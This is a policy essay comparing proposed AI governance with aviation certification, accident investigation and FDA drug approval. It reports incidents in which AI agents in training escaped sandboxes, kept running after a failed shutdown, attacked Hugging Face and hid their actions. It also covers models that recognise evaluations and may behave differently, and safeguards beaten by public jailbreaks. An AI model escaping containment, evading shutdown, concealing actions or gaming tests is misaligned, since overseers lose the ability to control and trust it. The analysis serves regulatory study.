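These examples already work poorly together. A run of 10^24 operations lasting 90 days would take only about 320 chips of the kind common in 2023 and 2024, so a developer could do it in a data centre too small to need a licence. The model would still need one, but the regulator could not learn about it from the data centre's report. The paper did say that the number of operations would need adjusting as algorithms improved.

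Auditors would then assess each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and the IAIO would certify the country as a whole. A government without the staff to supervise AI companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them, but the government would still have to impose any penalties. Countries with leading AI companies would do their own monitoring, so that foreign inspectors would not learn how the best models were made.

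Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Member countries would ban imports of goods and services whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export advanced chips to such countries. The paper argued that trade law permits both measures, since governments may restrict trade to protect life or essential security as long as they are not using safety as an excuse for protectionism.

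They also suggested requiring countries to adopt these bans to be certified. Normally someone has to organise punishment when a country breaks an agreement, and each government would rather leave that burden to others. Under this rule, punishment would follow automatically from laws already in force, and governments would have to act to prevent it.

The proposal also drew on two bodies outside aviation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, assesses how well governments fight money laundering.

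| Model | What it does | What the IAIO would take from it |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO and the FAA | ICAO audits countries, and the FAA limits flights from those that fall short | Certification of countries, with market access as the reward |
| IMO | Audits countries, whose ships other countries' ports may detain or turn away if they fall short | Enforcement written into each member's law, and help for members that struggle |
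| FATF | Judges countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and publishes lists of the weakest | A test of whether rules work in practice |

The FATF counted 76% of countries as compliant with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues cite this as a success, but they concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. They also point to the fall in airliner accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although far more people now fly. ICAO contributed to that fall, but so did jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts.

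### An imaginary country loses its certificate

Suppose a country called Norvia has one large AI company and a car industry that exports most of its output. It passes a licensing law, hires inspectors and applies to the IAIO. The auditors ask 200 questions and find 170 answers satisfactory, a score of 85%. If the pass mark is 80%, Norvia gets its certificate, and its AI company can buy advanced chips and sell its services in every member country. The proposal does not set a pass mark, and a real system might also fail a country for a single grave fault.

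Two years later the company trains a large model without a licence. The regulator finds out but does nothing, because the company employs 30,000 people and an election is near. When the auditors return, they find Norvia's laws still in order but its answers on enforcement unsatisfactory, and the score drops to 75%. The IAIO gives Norvia six months to act. Norvia misses the deadline and loses its certificate.

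Other members' laws now bar the company's AI services and chip exports to Norvia. They also bar Norvian cars whose brakes were designed with the company's model. The carmakers, who have done nothing wrong, press their government to deal with the AI company, much as Mexican airlines had good reason to want a better aviation authority. Norvia prosecutes the company, asks the IAIO to monitor it for a few years, and applies to be certified again.

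For this to work, customs officers in other countries would have to know which AI model had helped to design a product, such as a set of brakes. An aircraft from a Category 2 country can be seen when it lands, but software crosses borders unseen and leaves few marks on the finished product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and mention techniques for tracing digital files. Those techniques might show where a picture came from, but they would be much less useful for tracing an engineer's decision that drew on advice from an AI model.

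Losing the certificate would also do little about the unlicensed model. The FAA can stop an airline from adding flights, which limits the danger to its existing ones. But if the Norvian company had published its model's weights, people everywhere would still have their copies after Norvia lost its certificate.

### Does a model have anything like a certification basis?

A general-purpose AI model is harder to certify than an airliner, which has one main job and relies on physics that engineers understand. American rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and a maker can prove this by bending a wing in a hangar. The rules also reflect decades of accident investigations. A model's users may ask it for anything from a poem to a working cyberattack. No theory predicts what it will be able to do, and nobody knows what an equivalent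 safety margin would be. Models are simpler than aircraft in one respect, because every copy is identical and a regulator would not need to check manufacturing.

Aviation certification can handle some novelty, because the FAA can issue special conditions for an unfamiliar feature of an aircraft that is otherwise well understood. But for a frontier model, nearly the whole certification basis would consist of special conditions.

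Trager and colleagues listed the unpredictability of frontier AI among the facts that any system must take into account. Their proposed IAIO would certify countries and leave national regulators to judge the models. It would start only once governments had agreed on minimum standards. They also thought that some standards, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, could be written without deep knowledge of how the best models work.

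Certifying countries rather than AI models spares the international body from testing models, which it could not do, but leaves that task to national regulators. A country could then earn its certificate by faithfully running tests that reveal little about the danger. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this is a realistic worry. The United States has long scored well above the average in ICAO audits, and it had the laws, staff and procedures that auditors look for. But those audits would not have uncovered the problem with MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Other governments eventually protected passengers because they did not feel bound by the American certificate. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, European regulators followed a day later, and the FAA acted the day after that. Whether regulators should approve each AI model before release, for which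 medicines are the usual precedent, is a separate question, but the IAIO would depend on someone being able to assess models well.

### Who would decertify the United States?

Aviation ratings work largely because Mexico needs the American market more than the United States needs Mexican airlines. But the countries with the largest markets also make most frontier AI models. If the IAIO withdrew certification from the United States or China, its members would have to give up many of the best models and the goods made with them, and many members would probably break the rules instead. The system might therefore discipline Norvia but not the countries where most of the danger arises.

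The authors recognised that the powerful countries have less in common on AI than on aviation. They suggested reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, or beginning with a small group of like-minded governments. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says that a few major players might be enough to start. This seems right if the few include the United States. Without it, the members would lack the leading models and most of the chip designs they were supposed to withhold from others.

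A large market also needs certificates less than the proposal assumed. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based, so European officials can question a foreign developer directly without having to trust its home regulator. Smaller countries cannot easily do this, so they would gain more from a body that did the checking for them.

### What governments did with the idea

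Trager and colleagues cited the speed of the Chicago negotiations and wanted a global summit to set a timetable, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. Bletchley was the obvious occasion, but the governments there set no such timetable, and ministers met in Seoul more than six months later. None of the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris proposes certifying countries.

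In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups, a little like a country rating, and set different limits on the advanced chips each group could buy. Officials sorted countries mainly by their ties to the United States and did not audit how well each government supervised AI companies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

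China formally proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, the first major power to do so, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Huang's article supports the idea and suggests a treaty-based design that includes ICAO's expert committees and adds binding obligations to make up for what ICAO lacks. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) would have the European Union lead instead. Finland's call for an international institution in September 2026 did not mention certifying countries or restricting trade with those that failed.

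## Would aviation's way of learning from accidents work for AI?

Regulators certified the 737 MAX with a fault that investigators found only after people had died. Governments and airlines have long assumed that some faults will get past certification, so they also have a routine for learning from them. Governments must investigate serious accidents, the investigators do not answer to the regulator, and pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence. Researchers and campaigners have proposed copying parts of this routine for AI.

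### Accident investigation

Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part and bring advisers from the manufacturer. An event counts as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft disappears or is badly damaged. For all but the lightest aircraft, governments must also investigate serious incidents, which are events that nearly became accidents. Investigators have 30 days to send other governments a preliminary report, and should finish the final one within a year if they can.

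The annex states that an investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Police and courts may still pursue the people responsible, but must do so separately. Governments do not always follow the annex. Ethiopia took nearly four years to finish its report on the 737 MAX crash of 2019, and American and French investigators disputed parts of it.

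In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the industry. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, so its staff can say when a regulator's own decisions contributed to a crash. The board can demand documents and testimony, but it can only recommend changes. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). More than a year after the collision, Congress was still working on a bill to make government departments act on them.

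This work is fairly cheap. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) asked for $145 million and 445 staff, who also investigate accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an approach chart and descended too early. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

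The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, controllers and others can report such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally cannot use the report against the person who sent it, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

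Aviation's reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compared incident reporting in nine American industries. Near misses are useful partly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study the paper cites, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

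Flying has become far safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, put the worldwide risk at one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Reporting and investigation explain only part of this, because engines, simulators and navigation also improved. The causes are hard to separate, since investigations often led to the new equipment. Soon after the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required large airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

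### What AI developers have to report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. The framework is essentially a form with 29 fields. Using it is voluntary, but anyone who does must fill in seven of the fields.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to the largest developers and use similar definitions.

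| Rules | What counts | Who must hear of it, and when | Near misses | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure | Nobody | Yes, as "hazards" | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Death, serious harm of the kinds above, or a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Not on their own | Not automatic, but the AI Office can demand information and examine a model |
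| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Only the deception | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | As in California | None required |

California's clause on deception comes closest to aviation's interest in near misses, because it can apply even when nobody is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But catastrophe is a high standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and EU rules, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

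OpenAI also handles most of the tasks that aviation gives to outsiders. Under its framework, the company decides whether an event is a safety incident, investigates the cause, and then considers whether the law requires it to tell anyone. An airline has less room for judgement about a crash, because people outside the company usually know it happened.

### Whether the drafters borrowed from aviation

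The reporting provisions in these laws do not mention aviation, and their details suggest other models. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's act normally allows 15 days for a report, shortened to ten after a death and two for the most widespread harm. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices sets the same three deadlines and also uses the term "serious incident", which is unlikely to be a coincidence. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the one its Department of Financial Services had already set for banks and insurers to report cyberattacks. A single matching number is weaker evidence, but it is consistent with the choice of that department.

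The OECD's form has an indirect link to aviation. It draws on the OECD's records of product recalls and on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The database's founder credits much of aviation's safety record to archiving and analysing past accidents.

People who want stronger rules than these cite aviation much more openly. The Federation of American Scientists pointed to the confidential system for pilots when it proposed a voluntary reporting hub for AI. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a federal database complained that the government typically learns of AI failures from the news and added that "aviation doesn't work that way". In 2024 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. In early 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy offered Utah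 officials a procedure for such investigations. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* compared that procedure with inquiries into air accidents.

By the test for a graft, then, aviation has influenced the proposals but has left little trace in the rules that developers must follow.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI was training an agent to search for information. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns a website's name into a numerical address. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for another two and a half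 hours.

OpenAI published a technical report five days later and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the second such pause in three months. The first had followed the July attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI announced better security for its test environments. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

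An airline would have had to report a comparable failure. American operators must tell the NTSB immediately about certain malfunctions, including flight control failures, even if nobody is hurt, and must preserve the records. Investigators can then decide whether to open an inquiry. In OpenAI's case, they would have asked why the security work announced in August had missed the DNS gap and whether anyone had tested the shutdown. They would also have asked what the staff on duty did during those two and a half hours, and whether other training runs had used the same gap.

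That last question has no public answer yet. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not reply to requests for comment on this. An investigator with legal powers could have required OpenAI to answer.

An inquiry would also have produced recommendations for other companies. Several developers train agents in closed environments, and any of them might have left the same gap. OpenAI's report gave them a useful warning, but they didn't have to act on it or explain why they hadn't.

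The main drawback would have been slowness. A preliminary report due after 30 days would have arrived on 20 October, almost three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. A final report could have taken until September 2027, and by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model. Air crash investigators can issue urgent recommendations before they finish, and an AI investigator would need to do so routinely.

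Current rules probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident to any government. Nobody died, and finding a gap in a filter probably does not count as deceiving the developer under California's law. If it did, OpenAI had until 5 October to report it. New York's act was not yet in force. The EU's code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A few questions to a chatbot are unlikely to qualify, though an attack on an exchange might. OpenAI's own framework for complying with these rules mainly covers models it has released.

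The company therefore published its account largely by choice. Four days before the incident, it had introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the scheme and six earlier cases. The company was also setting up an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). That process could encourage engineers to speak up, but they would be reporting to their employer, whereas pilots can report to NASA instead.

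The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger case for outside investigators. Hundreds of agents took part and tried to hide what they were doing. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, an argument that appears in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. As far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the incident. California may have received a report under its clause on deception, but it keeps these reports confidential.

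A rule like Annex 13 would also help settle which country investigates. OpenAI's agents affected government websites in Australia as well as the United States. Under such a rule, Australia would lead the inquiry into the harm there, and American officials would join it with advisers from OpenAI.

### What is an AI accident?

Governments have not agreed on a definition, and vague definitions are easy to evade. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, faced with unclear rules on disclosing safety defects, denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

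In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This would be a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in this argument, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one.

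This definition fits the events of 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed "the model could not access the live internet". The agent disproved that assumption, so the incident would count even though nobody was hurt. Under a 24-hour rule, officials would have known by 21 September. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use. To cover this case, it would have to extend to training, which Ortega says is possible in principle for models that companies use internally.

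A developer could also file fewer reports by making fewer or vaguer claims, so someone else would have to check that its argument was specific enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, accepts that structured safety documents should be compulsory before frontier training continues. It also concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

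### Secrets and lawsuits

Investigators often need details of models and training data that developers keep confidential. Arnold and Llerena propose that Congress protect some confidential information by law, limit investigations to clearly defined events, and assign them to a single agency. Rivals can cooperate under such conditions, as they do in aviation, where manufacturers join NTSB inquiries partly to learn what happened.

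Removing names from incident reports would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. A report about a misread chart could come from thousands of crews, but very few companies run frontier training, so a knowledgeable reader could often guess which one was involved.

Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew of another incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. In aviation, American law prevents lawyers from using an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can still gather the underlying facts themselves. A similar rule for AI would make companies more willing to disclose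 incidents, while people could still sue them.

Protection can go too far, because some reporting is meant to expose careless companies. Wei and Heim cite research finding that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. They argue that a single system rarely works for both learning and punishment, since people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. AI would therefore need mandatory reporting to a regulator for serious harm, and a separate confidential channel for everything else.

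Ortega's plan borrows investigation from the NTSB and rule-making from the FAA, but gives both powers to one agency, which could order every relevant developer to change its safety procedures. Orders would get results faster than recommendations do, but combining the two powers would recreate the conflict that Congress removed in 1975, because the agency would sometimes investigate failures of its own rules.

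Even a well-protected channel may attract few reports. American rail regulators copied the pilots' system, with NASA again running it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim expect similar reluctance from AI developers, who compete fiercely and have almost no unions, which help run the schemes in aviation. They also worry that copying the FAA's close cooperation with airlines could lead to regulatory capture in AI.

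### Finding the cause

Crash investigators understand how metal breaks and can read the flight recorders, but nobody can yet reliably explain why a large AI model produced a particular output. Ortega would give investigators extensive access to run the model and some access to its inner workings, but accepts that this may not explain the output.

AI investigators would have one advantage over aviation investigators, because they could put a copy of the same model back into the same situation thousands of times and change one condition at a time, provided the developer had saved the model and its records. They also would not always need to explain the model. On 20 September the agent got out through an ordinary gap in a network filter and kept running because an ordinary shutdown system failed, and engineers know how to investigate both failures.

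## Should frontier models be approved before release, as medicines are?

Medicines regulators try to keep dangerous products from going on sale, whereas accident investigators start work after something has gone wrong. Several people who proposed rules for frontier AI in 2023 wanted dangerous models kept off the market in the same way as dangerous medicines.

### How a medicine reaches the market

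In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the syrup without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But the law let a drug go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. From 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, nearly all of them in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required proof that a drug works.

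A company that wants to sell a new drug begins with laboratory and animal tests. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and may start these if the agency does not object within 30 days. In Phase 1, the company usually gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, it tries the drug on up to several hundred patients. In Phase 3, it typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, and says in advance what will count as success, such as fewer heart attacks within a year. Few people therefore take a drug before anyone knows much about it. Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter human trials reach the market.

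The drug company pays for the trials and has to prove its case. FDA staff review the data, often redo the analysis themselves, and inspect some of the clinics and factories. They aim to finish a standard review about ten months after accepting the application. Because they weigh benefit against harm, they can approve even a very toxic cancer drug. If they find the evidence unconvincing, the company cannot sell the drug, even if nobody has proved it dangerous.

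Even large trials miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. A reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 would probably produce one or two cases in such a trial, which could look like chance. If ten million people then took the drug, the reaction would injure about 5,000 of them.

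After a medicine is approved, its maker must report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and the FDA can require new studies or warnings, or withdraw its approval. Merck's painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for five years when a further trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004.

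### Calls for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for specific dangers, such as a model copying itself onto other computers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, testified beside him and asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

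Marcus named medicines as his precedent. Altman's licensing proposal is weaker evidence of borrowing from them, since governments also license many other things, including banks and pilots. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, is similarly ambiguous. It proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. Each step has a counterpart in drug approval, but the paper treated licensing as only one possible way to enforce them.

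Later work drew on the FDA openly. In *Safe before sale* (December 2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended that developers carry the burden of proof and pass several approval points. *Certified Safe* (2024) reduced these to two, one before a very large training run and one before release, which correspond roughly to the FDA's permission to begin human trials and its permission to sell. *Certified Safe* also listed what could go wrong, including developers who release models without permission and regulators who cannot say what a model must do to pass.

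Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell pointed out that regulators would struggle to define the product, because many different firms may train, adapt and deploy the same model. They also thought the possible harms were too uncertain to assign probabilities to and could spread well beyond a model's users. They did not rule out approval, but thought regulators should first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

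### What governments agreed to at Bletchley

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the European Union and leading developers endorsed a statement that governments would have a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". The statement left developers responsible for safety testing and did not specify what would happen to a model that did badly in testing.

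Companies were slow to give governments even early access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute anything like access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that let it examine their major new models before and after release.

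In the autumn of 2024 the two institutes ran their first joint test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its skill in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. The American testers found that publicly known tricks defeated the safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model anyway. The release probably posed little danger, because other companies' safeguards were just as weak and the model was not very capable by today's standards. But the institutes had no power to block a release, even of a more dangerous model.

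Voluntary testing has since spread. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to evaluations before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements. The American institute, which has changed its name twice, is now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, a very different role from the FDA's.

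Governments kept the drug model's idea that outside experts should look at a product before the public gets it, but dropped the developer's legal duty to prove its case and the regulator's veto. Few people noticed that they also dropped the requirement to show that the product works. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that AI regulators should ask about benefits too. Without that information, a regulator cannot accept a serious risk for a larger gain, as the FDA does with cancer drugs. It has to set a fixed level of danger that no model may exceed, however useful.

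### Safety cases

Another way to put the burden of proof on developers is to require them to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice grew out of British nuclear licensing after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Britain extended it to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and aviation and railways use it too. The operator of a British oil platform writes its own safety case but may not start production until the regulator has accepted it.

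A safety case suits an unfamiliar technology because the regulator does not need to write a complete list of tests beforehand. The developer chooses the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. For example, part of the safety case for releasing a model that is fairly good at hacking might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not enable an unskilled person to shut down a hospital's computers |
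| Argument | An attacker has to find a weakness, get in, and spread through the network, and the model does not help novices enough to do all three |
| Evidence | Thirty novices used the model against a copy of a hospital's network for two weeks, and none got past the second step |
| Assumptions | The copy was as well defended as a real hospital, and the novices tried as hard as criminals would |
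| Possible flaw | The model may have recognised the test and held back |

A reviewer could challenge the evidence using the same arithmetic as in drug trials. If none of 30 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, which is far too high if thousands of criminals have the model. The developer would then have to test more people, add safeguards or make a more modest claim.

In November 2024, staff at the UK institute and researchers from GovAI published a template for a safety case arguing that a model is not capable enough to assist a serious cyberattack. In 2025 the institute's staff helped sketch a different kind of safety case, for a model that might be willing to cause harm but whose developer monitors it closely enough to prevent this. The second kind matters more as models improve, because a developer cannot claim that a very capable model is too weak to be dangerous.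 The institute uses these documents for research, and developers do not need its approval to release a model.

OpenAI went further in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now writes safety cases and reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it to the public. These stages resemble the phases of a drug trial because each exposes more people than the last, though OpenAI could have thought of starting small without the FDA's example. Writing assumptions down had already helped after OpenAI's September breach, because everyone could see which one had failed.

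But OpenAI is still judging its own argument. Safety cases have failed before when the people writing them already believed the system was safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and had treated the document largely as paperwork. An AI company is even more tempted to do the same, because rivals are about to release their own models.

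### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug has a stated use and a result that doctors can measure. If a company says that a pill lowers blood pressure, a trial can show by how much. Unlike a drug or an airliner, a general-purpose model has no one main use, so a regulator would first have to choose what to measure. This difficulty comes from the model's generality. An AI program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans can go through a trial much as a drug can. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024.

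The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, and about one in five American prescriptions is for such a use. An AI regulator could also check only whether a model crosses a few lines, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and ignore its other abilities. The original text of one American bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), sets such a line at about the same level as OpenAI's framework, 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Courts could apply that definition after a disaster, but testers trying to prevent one can measure only substitutes, such as a novice's score on a laboratory task, and have to guess how these relate to deaths.

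Drug trials also benefit from testing patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug, whereas model testers cannot recruit a random sample of the people who will try to misuse it. A safeguard that withstands 10,000 ordinary attempts may fail against one ingenious person, who can then publish the method for others to use.

A worse problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model could tell which was the test about 83% of the time, while people were right 92% of the time. The experiment showed that models can often recognise a test, and so could behave better during one, but it did not show that they do.

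Unlike a drug, an AI model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Cars have done this. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and turned up pollution controls that it otherwise kept low. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. European regulators responded by adding tests on ordinary roads. AI testers can similarly replay real conversations to a model, or watch it after release, when it is already in use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, but a model might learn to behave this way without its developer knowing.

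Approval before release may also come too late. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a rule about sales would not have covered them. Drug regulation addresses this problem by requiring companies to get permission before the first volunteer takes a dose, and *Certified Safe* puts its first approval point even earlier, before training. Unlike patients in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

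The other difficulty is time. A ten-month review, on top of years of trials, would leave a model far behind its rivals by the time it went on sale. An AI regulator would need to decide in weeks, using tests it had prepared in advance.

### How Washington began to control releases

In 2026 the American government started to restrict releases without a new law. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The scheme is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government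 Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the scheme does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an American legal journal, argued that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing or new law.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used existing export controls to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company took the models down. Two weeks later the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but kept the controls for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*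 (2026).

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

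A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline. The think tank has long opposed Trump, but the dates support its reading. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the action against Anthropic, when a company would have found it hard to refuse.

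Washington has something like the FDA's veto, but few of the safeguards that make that veto tolerable. The FDA acts under a law, publishes its standards and must explain its decisions to companies, which can challenge a refusal in court. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House showed its framework to a group of companies in August and did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) added that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

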